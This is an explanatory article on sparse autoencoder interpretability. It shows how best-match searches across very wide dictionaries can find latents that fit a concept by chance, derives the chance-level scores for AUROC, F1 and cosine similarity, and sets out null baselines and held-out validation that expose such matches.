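# Chance matches between concepts and latents in very wide sparse dictionaries, and the baselines that expose them

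## What it means to say that a latent matches a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a list that may have millions of entries. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use the list as an index of what the larger network represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that SAEs trained on the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, had entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception.

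Researchers often support the claim that a latent matches a concept by scoring every latent in the dictionary against examples labelled for the concept and pointing to the one with the highest score. But the best of a million latents can score well even if none of them is related to the concept. To judge the score, researchers need to know what best score the same search would give if the property they are claiming were absent.

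### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the model's activation for that token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries, so each activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

The usual picture of such spaces comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses "feature" for an interpretable property of the input, and calls a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

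Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use those for features. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others appear faintly active. This interference stays low if each feature is absent from most inputs, since overlapping features then rarely occur together. One of their toy networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were common, it stored only the two most important, and as they became rare, it began to store more than two. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and the idea that large models store concepts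 as directions is still a hypothesis.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large enough collection of activations. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder computes one number for each of *m* hidden units:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Its decoder then adds up one direction per unit, weighted by those numbers:

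$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,d_j$$

Here *x* is the activation, *z* the vector of *m* unit values, and *x̂* the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* so that *x̂* is close to *x* while only a few units are active. Designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active units. Templeton and colleagues penalised the total size of the values, whereas Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the *k* largest values for each input and set the others to zero.

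Each hidden unit is a latent. Its encoder part determines when it fires, and when it fires it adds its decoder direction *d<sub>j</sub>* to the reconstruction. Many papers call these units features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latents", to reserve "feature" for the conceptual properties that the model is supposed to represent. The separate word is useful because a match score is meant to test whether a latent corresponds to such a property.

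An SAE is trained without concept labels, so training does not establish whether a latent matches a concept. Good reconstruction does not establish this either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, and still have no interesting structure.

The full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Widths vary enormously:

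- The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for the Qwen family of language models, have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents.
- McDougall and colleagues released widths from 16,000 to one million for Google's Gemma 3 models. A download page for one of these models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000.
- Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents.
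- Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4.

Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before a latent for them appears, which is a reason to use wide dictionaries. But nominal width overstates the number of working latents. In their three dictionaries, roughly 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary. A dead latent cannot be chosen as a concept's best match when the choice depends on firing, so the number of live latents is then the better count of candidates.

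### Scoring one latent against one concept

The table covers one latent and ten invented passages, four of which mention a bridge. Each passage has one label, but the latent has a value at every token, so those values have to be pooled. The table uses the highest value in each passage.

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a bridge | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
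| Highest value of the latent | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent fires on five passages, and three of them mention a bridge. *Precision* is the share of firings that are correct, here 3/5 or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of bridge passages that the latent catches, 3/4 or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

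These three scores ignore how strongly the latent fires. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the order of the latent's values. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bridge passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen other passage, with ties counting as half. Among the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, the bridge passage's wins and half-counted ties add up to 19, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

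*Single-latent probing accuracy* is the accuracy of a simple classifier whose only input is this latent's value. Because the input is a single number, the classifier amounts to a cutoff. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 classifies eight of the ten passages correctly, for an accuracy of 0.80.

Whether a value is good depends on the score and the labels. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the latent ranks passages no better than chance. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right on six of these ten passages, so the latent's accuracy of 0.80 should be compared with 0.60. F1 is easier to misread. A latent that fired on every passage would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.40, giving an F1 of 0.57, not far below the 0.67 of the latent in the table. These baselines apply only to a latent that the researcher chose before looking at the labels.

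*Cosine similarity* works differently, because it compares directions and needs no labelled passages at the moment of scoring. For a known concept direction *f* and a decoder direction *d*, it is

$$\cos(f, d) = \frac{f \cdot d}{\|f\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and a known direction is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In two dimensions, a known direction (1, 0) and a latent direction (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.8. The cleanest source of known directions is artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, then looked for each one among the latents. Cosine similarity measures the decoder, while the other scores measure when the latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a latent can do well on one kind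 of score and badly on the other.

### The best-match search

So far there has been one latent. In practice researchers start from the concept and do not know which latent to test, so they test all of them:

1. Collect examples and label each one for the presence or absence of the concept.
2. Run the model on the examples, pass the activations through the SAE's encoder, and record the value of every latent.
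3. Pool the values into one number per latent and example. For precision, recall and F1, reduce that number further to "fired" or "did not fire".
4. Score every latent against the same labels.
5. Keep the latent with the highest score and report it as the match.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, who work with image models, write the procedure as one line:

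$$l_a^{*} = \arg\max_{l}\; F_1(y_a,\, z^{l}_{bin})$$

Here *y<sub>a</sub>* lists which images have attribute *a*, and *z<sup>l</sup><sub>bin</sub>* lists the images on which latent *l* fires. The paper also offers a version that assembles a small group of latents for each attribute, because an SAE may split one concept over several latents. That version has even more candidates to choose from.

Gao and colleagues ran the search with 61 classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and recorded the lowest loss (prediction error). With 16 million latents, this would require about a billion classifiers. They used each latent's value before the step that zeroes all but the largest values, so even a latent that never fires can be scored.

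*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, saves computation by training a classifier on only one latent. It ranks the latents by the difference between their mean value on positive examples and on negative examples, and picks the top one. For the latent in the table, these means are 3.0 and 0.67. The ranking still covers the whole dictionary, so this is also a best-match search. The cosine version takes the largest similarity between the known direction and any latent in the dictionary.

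One can also start from the latent and look for a name. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, had one language model name latents from passages of clinical-trial protocols, and kept a name only if a second model could pick out, from the name alone, the held-out passages on which the latent fired. This method varies the description for a fixed latent, and the main danger is a description that is too loose. A best-match search instead looks for the latent that best fits a fixed concept. The danger there lies in step 5, because picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate how well the chosen latent matches the concept. This upward bias is called the selection effect.

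### Four reasons for an undeserved match

A high score from a best-match search can mislead in four ways.

Suppose the winning latent in the bridge example fires on semicolons, and three of the four bridge passages happened to contain one. In the next thousand passages, semicolons are no more common in bridge passages than in others, so the latent's score drops sharply. The original match was *sampling luck*, meaning that it held only in the first ten passages.

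Collecting more labelled passages eliminates sampling luck but not *coverage luck*. If the model represents bridges, bridge passages will differ from the others along some direction in activation space, and any latent sufficiently aligned with that direction will separate the two groups on both old and new data. Among a million random directions, one may be sufficiently aligned. If a random dictionary of the same width contains an equally good match, then the number of directions, rather than the SAE's training, explains the score.

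A match may also reflect *input structure*. Suppose nearly all the passages about bridges contain the token "bridge". Even a network with random weights carries information about which token is present, and an SAE trained on that network could learn a latent that responds to "bridge". The latent would track the passages, but the match would not show that the network had learned anything about bridges.

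*Confounded labels* are a problem with the examples. If every bridge passage came from a travel guide and every other passage from a court report, a latent for travel writing would score as well as a latent for bridges. Klotz and colleagues similarly warn that a latent for images may follow the background, or an object that usually appears with the attribute, instead of the attribute itself.

The remedies differ because the causes do. Several are null baselines, in which the researcher repeats the search in a setting constructed to lack the claimed property and records the score.

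| Control | What the researcher does | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out validation | Chooses the latent on one set of examples and scores it on another | Sampling luck |
| Permuted labels | Shuffles the labels and repeats the whole search | Sampling luck, including the selection effect |
| Random directions | Searches an equally large set of random directions in the same activations | Coverage luck |
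| Partly frozen dictionary | Trains an SAE with its encoder or decoder weights fixed at random values | Coverage luck |
| Random-model dictionary | Trains an SAE on a network whose weights are random | Input structure |
| Separating examples | Tests the latent where the concept and its usual companions come apart | Confounded labels |

The partly frozen dictionary and the random-model dictionary are easy to confuse because both involve random weights. The partly frozen dictionary is a partly random SAE on an intact language model, while the random-model dictionary is a normally trained SAE on a language model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats them as challenges to different sources of apparent interpretability.

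Confounding is the hardest of the four to catch because none of the null baselines tests for it. The travel-writing latent will do just as well on held-out passages if they come from the same two sources. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with travel writing as well as with bridges, so the latent will also beat the shuffled search. It may also beat random directions and a random-model dictionary, since the language model may well have learned to recognise travel writing and the SAE to isolate it. Only different examples will expose the confound, such as court reports about bridges and travel guides that don't mention any. To check for confounding, Klotz and colleagues constructed pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. In the survey's grading of evidence for predictive claims, good performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline counts as moderate support, and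 checks for confounding belong to the stronger grade.

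## How high the best score climbs by chance

The bridge example has ten passages, four with a bridge and six without. A latent that has nothing to do with bridges, and whose values on the ten passages all differ, ranks them in a random order. The top four places are equally likely to hold any of 210 sets of four passages, and one of those sets is the four bridge passages. The latent therefore has a 1 in 210 chance of a perfect AUROC. Among a million such latents, about 4,800 would have a perfect AUROC, and a best-match search would return one of them.

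Perfect scores quickly become rare as passages are added. With 8 bridge passages and 12 others, there are 125,970 possible sets, so about eight of the million latents would still score perfectly by chance. With 16 and 24, there are 63 billion sets, and the chance that even one latent scores perfectly falls to about 1 in 60,000. No plausible increase in the width of the dictionary would offset the effect of doubling the labelled examples twice.

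### The best of N standardized scores

The same trade-off between latents and examples holds for scores short of perfect. To compare different kinds of score, subtract the average score μ₀ of an unrelated latent and divide by σ₀, the standard deviation of its score from one random set of labels to another:

$$Z = \frac{S - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

With enough examples, *Z* approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of that distribution above a value *t* shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among *N* unrelated latents, the number scoring above *t* is then roughly $N e^{-t^2/2}$, which drops to one at

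$$t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Beyond that point, a search is unlikely to find anything by luck.

This counting argument has a short rigorous counterpart, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out for a different purpose. Choose any positive number δ. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the largest of *N* positive terms is at most their sum, so

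$$e^{\delta\,E[\max Z_i]} \;\le\; E\!\left[e^{\delta \max Z_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\!\left[e^{\delta Z_i}\right] = N e^{\delta^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

$$E[\max Z_i] \le \frac{\ln N}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

The right-hand side has its minimum value, √(2 ln *N*), when δ is also √(2 ln *N*). The derivation doesn't require the latents to be independent, so the limit also holds for latents that fire together.

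For independent latents the expected best is slightly below this limit. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2018), in *On the cover time of the emerging giant*, a paper on random walks, give the correction:

$$E[\max Z_i] \approx \sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln N}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

| Number of unrelated latents | Limit √(2 ln *N*) | Expected best *Z* |
|---|---|---|
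| 16,000 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 16 million | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 34 million | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to 34 million, a factor of more than 2,000, raises the expected best *Z* only from 4.0 to 5.5. The growth is slow because the tail of the normal distribution thins out so fast. About one fourteenth as many unrelated latents score above 5.4 as above 4.9, so raising the best score from 4.9 to 5.4 takes roughly fourteen times as many latents. For a million latents, the best *Z* varies from search to search with a standard deviation of only about 0.24.

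To return to the original scale, multiply by σ₀ and add μ₀:

$$\text{expected best score} \approx \mu_0 + \sigma_0 \, E[\max Z_i]$$

The number of labelled examples affects the best chance score through σ₀, which for most scores is proportional to one over the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the amount by which the best unrelated latent's score exceeds the average. Widening the dictionary would cancel this reduction only if it doubled √(2 ln *N*), which requires raising *N* to the fourth power, for example from a million latents to 10<sup>24</sup>.

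### AUROC and probing accuracy

An unrelated latent has an average AUROC of 0.5. With *n*₁ positive examples, *n*₀ negative ones and no ties, every ordering of the examples is equally likely, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 50 examples that contain the concept and 50 that don't, the AUROC of an unrelated latent has a standard deviation of √(101/30,000), or 0.058. The best of a million unrelated latents should reach about 0.5 + 4.9 × 0.058, or 0.78. Many readers would take an AUROC of 0.78 from a single latent as decent evidence for a match.

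| Positives and negatives | σ₀ | Best of 65,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 50 and 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The second row is the difficult case in practice. Negative examples are usually easy to collect, but adding thousands of them to 50 positives helps only up to a point, because the size of the rarer class limits how far σ₀ can fall, in this case to √(1/(12 *n*₁)). Templeton and colleagues needed their widest dictionaries for rare concepts, so the searches with the most candidates tend to have the fewest positive examples.

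Single-latent probing accuracy behaves much like AUROC. If the researcher picks the cutoff on the same examples used to measure accuracy, the best of a million unrelated latents reaches an average accuracy of about 0.76 with 50 examples of each kind and about 0.56 with 1,000 of each.

These AUROC figures use the normal approximation, which is least accurate in the far tail, where the best of many scores falls. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and with 50 examples of each kind its true tail is thinner than the normal curve's. The number of orderings that score at least 4.7 standard deviations above the mean is a little under half what the approximation predicts. Using the actual distribution of orderings lowers the first row of the table from 0.78 to about 0.77 for a million latents and from 0.81 to about 0.80 for 16 million. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the difference is negligible.

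Ties are a bigger problem, since an SAE sets most values to zero. Suppose a latent fires on 10 of the 100 examples and all 10 are positive. Those 10 rank above all 50 negatives, but the other 40 positives tie with the negatives, so the latent's AUROC is only 0.60. No latent that fires on 10 examples can do better. To reach 0.78 without firing on any negative, a latent has to fire on 28 of the 50 positives. The table therefore describes latents with distinct values on nearly all examples. It applies to the search by Gao and colleagues, who scored values from before the sparsity step, but it overstates the chance level for a dictionary of rarely firing latents.

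How often a latent fires also depends on the pooling. Taking the highest value per passage can make a latent that is rare among tokens common among passages. For example, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, independently of position, fires somewhere in about 39 per cent of 500-token passages.

Benchmarks tend to use more than 100 examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial probing tasks modelled on those in SAEBench, with up to 512 positives and 512 negatives for training and up to 1,500 of each for testing. With a training set of that size, the best AUROC among a million unrelated latents would be about 0.59, so sampling luck could not explain a score of 0.8. Some of the tasks test concepts that the dictionary was too narrow to learn. These serve as negative controls, because a search returns a best-scoring latent for those concepts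 too.

A score that hardly changes between runs can still be due entirely to chance. Chanin ran SAEBench's single-latent probing test five times, with different random seeds, on one dictionary of 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The mean accuracy was 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The standard deviation measures how repeatable the score is. The selection effect raises the score in every run, and a latent that points in a useful direction by luck does so in all five.

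### Precision and F1 for latents that rarely fire

For precision and F1, the latent either fires on an example or does not, so exact counts can replace the normal approximation. Consider again 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and an unrelated latent that fires on 10 of the 100. The probability that all 10 are positive is the number of ways to choose 10 positives divided by the number of ways to choose any 10 examples:

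$$\frac{\binom{50}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.00059$$

A million such latents would include about 590 with perfect precision. Each of these fires on ten examples, all of the concept, so someone shown only those ten would find the match convincing. But the latent misses the other 40 of the 50 positives, so its recall is 0.20 and its F1 is only 0.33.

In general, if a latent fires on *k* examples and *h* of them are among the *n*₁ positives, precision is *h*/*k* and recall is *h*/*n*₁, which gives

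$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{k + n_1}$$

The next table describes the typical best-scoring latent among a million that are unrelated to the concept and all fire on the same number of examples. The AUROC uses only whether the latent fires, not how strongly.

| Examples on which each latent fires | Positives among them, typical best | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (about 28,000 latents) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
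| 10 | 10 (about 590 latents) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Among latents unrelated to the concept, a search by precision will pick out rare ones, because the less often a latent fires, the more likely it is to reach perfect precision by chance. A search by F1 will favour latents that fire often. If a dictionary contains both sorts, switching from precision to F1 can change the winner from a latent that fires five times to one that fires on half the examples.

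In the bridge example, answering "yes" every time gave an F1 of 0.57. If a share *p* of the examples is positive (the prevalence), the same calculation gives

$$F_1^{\text{always yes}} = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

At a prevalence of one half, this is 0.67. The best unrelated latent in the last row scores 0.74, only slightly better than using no latent, and the perfectly precise latents score much worse.

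When a concept is rare, the always-yes baseline is close to zero, so beating it is little evidence of a real match. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 passages mention a concept and that a million unrelated latents each fire on 10 passages. About 80 of the latents will fire on three of the passages that mention the concept, for an F1 of 0.3, and about one will fire on four, for an F1 of 0.4. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.02. Searching over many latents can therefore produce an F1 twenty times the baseline by chance, and a researcher who compared the best latent only with the always-yes classifier would not notice.

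### Cosine similarity

Because cosine similarity with a known direction involves no labelled passages, a high value can reflect coverage luck but not sampling luck.

The mathematics is almost the same for chance correlations as for chance cosines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench* that the squared cosine between two random directions in *D* dimensions follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1/2 and (*D* − 1)/2. The cosine itself has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*D*. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) shows that the squared correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables measured on *n* examples follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. The two distributions are identical when *D* = *n* − 1, because a correlation is the cosine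 between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean. Adding labelled examples therefore shrinks chance correlations in the same way that adding dimensions shrinks chance cosines.

When there are few examples, an unrelated latent can match a concept very closely by chance. With 100 examples, the highest correlation between a concept and any of a million unrelated, normally distributed latents is about 0.46. With ten examples, it is about 0.98. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection* points out that for a fixed number of examples, the best correlation can approach 1 as the number of candidates grows. Statisticians who work with gene data and other very wide tables call this spurious correlation.

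Chance cosines are low because activation spaces have many dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 1/48, or 0.021. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on this model. For that many random directions, the expected best *Z* is 4.3, so the best cosine with a given target is about 4.3 × 0.021, or 0.09.

The artificial data had only 100 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 3,200 latents. The cosine between random directions in this space has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the normal approximation gives an expected best cosine of 0.36. The exact distribution has a thinner tail and gives a median best cosine of about 0.34. The best chance match is almost four times as high as in the earlier example, with less than a twentieth as many latents, because the space has far fewer dimensions.

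Some studies ignore the sign of the cosine, so that a latent pointing directly away from the target counts as a match. This doubles the number of chances and raises the second figure to about 0.36, while the first stays near 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value and give the exact distribution of the best match for one of *N* random directions among the others:

$$P\left(\max |\cos| \le x\right) = \left[F_D(x^2)\right]^{N-1}$$

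Here *F<sub>D</sub>* is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta law, the probability that a squared cosine is at or below a given value. For the 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions in its artificial benchmark, the paper reports an average best match of about 0.15. Its rule of thumb, √(ln *N*/*D*), gives only 0.11 for the same numbers. The rule appears to be missing a factor of 2, since √(2 ln *N*/*D*) gives 0.16 and agrees with the derivation above.

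Both versions of the rule take the logarithm of the number of directions but not of the dimension, so the dimension has a stronger effect on the best score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even with ten trillion directions, the average best match drops below 0.1 once the space has 6,000 dimensions.

High cosines are therefore unlikely to occur by chance. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least *t* with a given target is at most $e^{-Dt^2/2}$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that this bound is about 10<sup>−320</sup> for a cosine of 0.8 in 2,304 dimensions. Even in 100 dimensions, it is only about 10<sup>−14</sup>. Chance is also a poor explanation for the cosines Chanin measured for trained dictionaries on the 768-dimensional data. When he paired their latents one to one with the true directions, most dictionaries had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79,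 compared with 0.15 or less for random latents.

### When activations occupy few dimensions

All of this assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space. Real activations usually vary much more along some axes than others. If the concept direction and the latents both lie mostly along the high-variance axes, they have fewer dimensions in which to differ, so chance cosines are higher.

A simple way to express this is an effective dimension. Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the variance of the activations along the *i*-th of a set of perpendicular axes, chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. For two random directions that follow the same pattern of variances, the average squared cosine is roughly one over

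$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension is 2,304 if all 2,304 variances are equal, and 100 if 100 axes share all the variance equally. In the second case, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.41 with the target instead of 0.09.

The way a researcher draws random directions therefore matters. Korznikov and colleagues initialized dictionaries with random weights in two ways. One draws directions uniformly from the sphere, and the other draws them from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens of web text. If activations vary much more along some axes than others, the first method would understate how close a random direction can come to a concept that lies along the high-variance axes.

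A latent with a low cosine to the concept direction can also have a high AUROC. Suppose the positive and negative examples form two clouds, each equally wide in every direction, whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart along the concept direction. If a latent has a cosine of 0.09 to that direction, the centres are 0.9 standard deviations apart along the latent's own direction. If the latent's value follows the position along its own direction, its AUROC is about 0.74. Adding examples does not lower this figure, because the latent carries some information about the labels. The AUROC calculations in the earlier table assume that the latents carry none, so they do not limit coverage luck.

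### The effective number of latents

In these formulas, *N* is the number of independent candidates, which a dictionary's width approximates only roughly at best. The effective number of latents is the number of independent latents that would produce the same expected best score as the dictionary. Several things make it smaller than the width.

Dead latents are the simplest case when the score depends on firing. Excluding them reduces Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary from 34 million candidates to roughly 12 million. Because *N* is inside a logarithm, this lowers the expected best *Z* only from 5.5 to 5.3. The number of live latents also depends on how much text is examined. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some latents they had counted as dead over a million samples did fire occasionally. But in a search on 100 passages, any latent that doesn't fire on those passages is effectively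 dead.

Duplicate latents don't raise the best score either. If a dictionary of one million latents contained ten copies each of 100,000 different latents, the best score would be the best of 100,000. The expected best *Z* would be 4.4 instead of 4.9, and the AUROC on 50 positives and 50 negatives would be about 0.76 instead of 0.78. Latents that differ only on legal texts also count as copies if the labelled examples contain no legal texts, because they get the same score.

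Between duplicates and independent latents lie the correlated ones. Long passages, for example, give every latent more opportunities for a high maximum, so pooled values tend to rise and fall together. If the positives happen to be longer than the negatives, many latents score above average at once. The standard way to handle the simplest version of this, which *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses in a proof, splits each score into a part that all latents share and a part of its own. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ,

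$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\;\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_i$$

where ξ₀ and all the ξ<sub>i</sub> are independent standard normal variables. The shared part ξ₀ is the same for every latent, so it cannot help one beat another, and its average is zero. Only the individual parts contribute to the expected best:

$$E[\max Z_i] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[\max \xi_i]$$

For a million latents with ρ = 0.1, the expected best score is 4.6, about the same as for 300,000 independent latents. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 3.4, the expected best for only about 2,000 independent latents. In any single search, the shared part moves all the scores up or down together. With ρ = 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.7, so the best score is lower on average but varies much more from one set of labels to the next.

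Real dictionaries have clusters of related latents, so no single ρ describes their correlations. However, Frieze and colleagues observe that, asymptotically, normal variables have the largest expected maximum when they are independent. Putting a dictionary's full width into the formula therefore gives an approximate upper limit on the best score expected from sampling luck, provided that each score is close to normal and has the stated standard deviation.

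The ceiling no longer applies when the search covers more than individual latents, as in Klotz and colleagues' option of matching a concept to a small group of latents. A million latents form about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> groups of four, which raises the limit √(2 ln *N*) from 5.3 to 10.2. The actual best score will be lower because the groups overlap heavily, but freely fitting the weights within each group would raise it again. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses simulated variables unrelated to the target to show that the highest correlation rises with the number of variables, and that the best combination of four can correlate very strongly with the target. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of this maximum for combinations of any fixed size, so that researchers can check whether a correlation exceeds what an unrelated target would give.

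For a trained dictionary, measuring the chance level is usually easier than estimating the effective number of latents. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search measures the chance level while leaving the dead latents, the duplicates and all the correlations between latents unchanged.

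## Testing the chosen latent on data that did not choose it

A researcher can avoid estimating the chance level by using held-out validation, which means scoring the winning latent on examples that played no part in the search. The latent's search score was the highest of a million, but if the latent is unrelated to the concept, its expected AUROC on the new examples is 0.5, however many others it beat. Held-out validation usually takes three sets of examples, because the researcher usually has other choices to make besides which latent to pick.

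### Selection, tuning and test sets

1. On the *selection set*, score every latent and keep the best one.
2. On the *tuning set*, choose the cutoff above which the latent counts as firing, along with any other setting.
3. On the *test set*, score that latent with that cutoff, once.

AUROC needs no cutoff, so two sets can be enough, one for choosing the latent and one for testing it. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 need a third set for fitting the cutoff. If the researcher fits the cutoff to the test set, even a single unrelated latent picked in advance will look useful. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the best cutoff gives such a latent an average accuracy of 0.56 instead of 0.50.

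In the earlier search over a million unrelated latents with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the winner had an AUROC of about 0.78. On 50 new positives and 50 new negatives, its expected AUROC is 0.50, and about 95 per cent of the time its measured AUROC will be between 0.39 and 0.61. If the dictionary also has a latent that tracks the concept, with an AUROC of 0.85 over unlimited data, that latent will usually score between 0.77 and 0.93 on both the selection set and the test set. It will therefore nearly always win the search.

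The search may miss a weaker match, which then never gets tested. A latent with a true AUROC of 0.75 would beat the best of the million unrelated latents only about one time in three. The rest of the time, the search picks an unrelated latent, which then scores about 0.5 on the test set. A poor held-out score is therefore evidence against the chosen latent, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has no match.

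One remedy is to shortlist the top 100 latents on the selection set, then pick the best of them on the tuning set. The latent with a true AUROC of 0.75 would make the shortlist about three times in four. The best unrelated latent on the shortlist should reach only about 0.65 on the tuning set. The test set still has to be separate, because the researcher has now used the tuning set to choose a latent.

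Real matches can also score lower on held-out data. If 20 latents all have a true AUROC of 0.80, which can happen when an SAE splits a concept, the best of them may reach 0.88 on the selection set and then fall back to 0.80 on new data. A drop of that size is expected when picking the highest scorer from several good latents, whereas a drop to 0.5 means that the original score was due to chance.

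When there are too few examples for three sets, researchers often use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and holds out each part in turn. The search must be rerun each time without the held-out examples. Different rounds may pick different latents, and the average score then measures how well the search works rather than how well any one latent matches the concept.

### Hidden searches

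Researchers make many other choices that could raise the score, such as which layer and dictionary to use and whether to pool by mean or maximum. With ten layers, three dictionaries per layer and these two pooling rules, a search over a million latents becomes a search over 60 million candidates. This does little extra harm if every choice is made on the selection set. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the best AUROC expected by chance rises from 0.78 to at most 0.83, and a separate test set removes the excess.

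Making the same choices on the test set does much more harm. Suppose the researcher finds the best latent for each of the 60 combinations on the selection set, scores all 60 winners on the test set, and reports the highest score. If all 60 are unrelated to the concept, the reported AUROC will be about 0.63 on average. With ten combinations, it would be 0.59. The expected maximum rises fastest over the first few candidates, so comparing just a few on the test set can undo much of the benefit of having one.

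Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals or countries inside a language model, one of which uses SAEs. To choose latents, they try nine cutoffs for each latent and compute the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) at each cutoff. The MCC is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the latent's value exceeds the cutoff and whether the example belongs to the concept. They rank the latents by their highest MCC and take the top 16.

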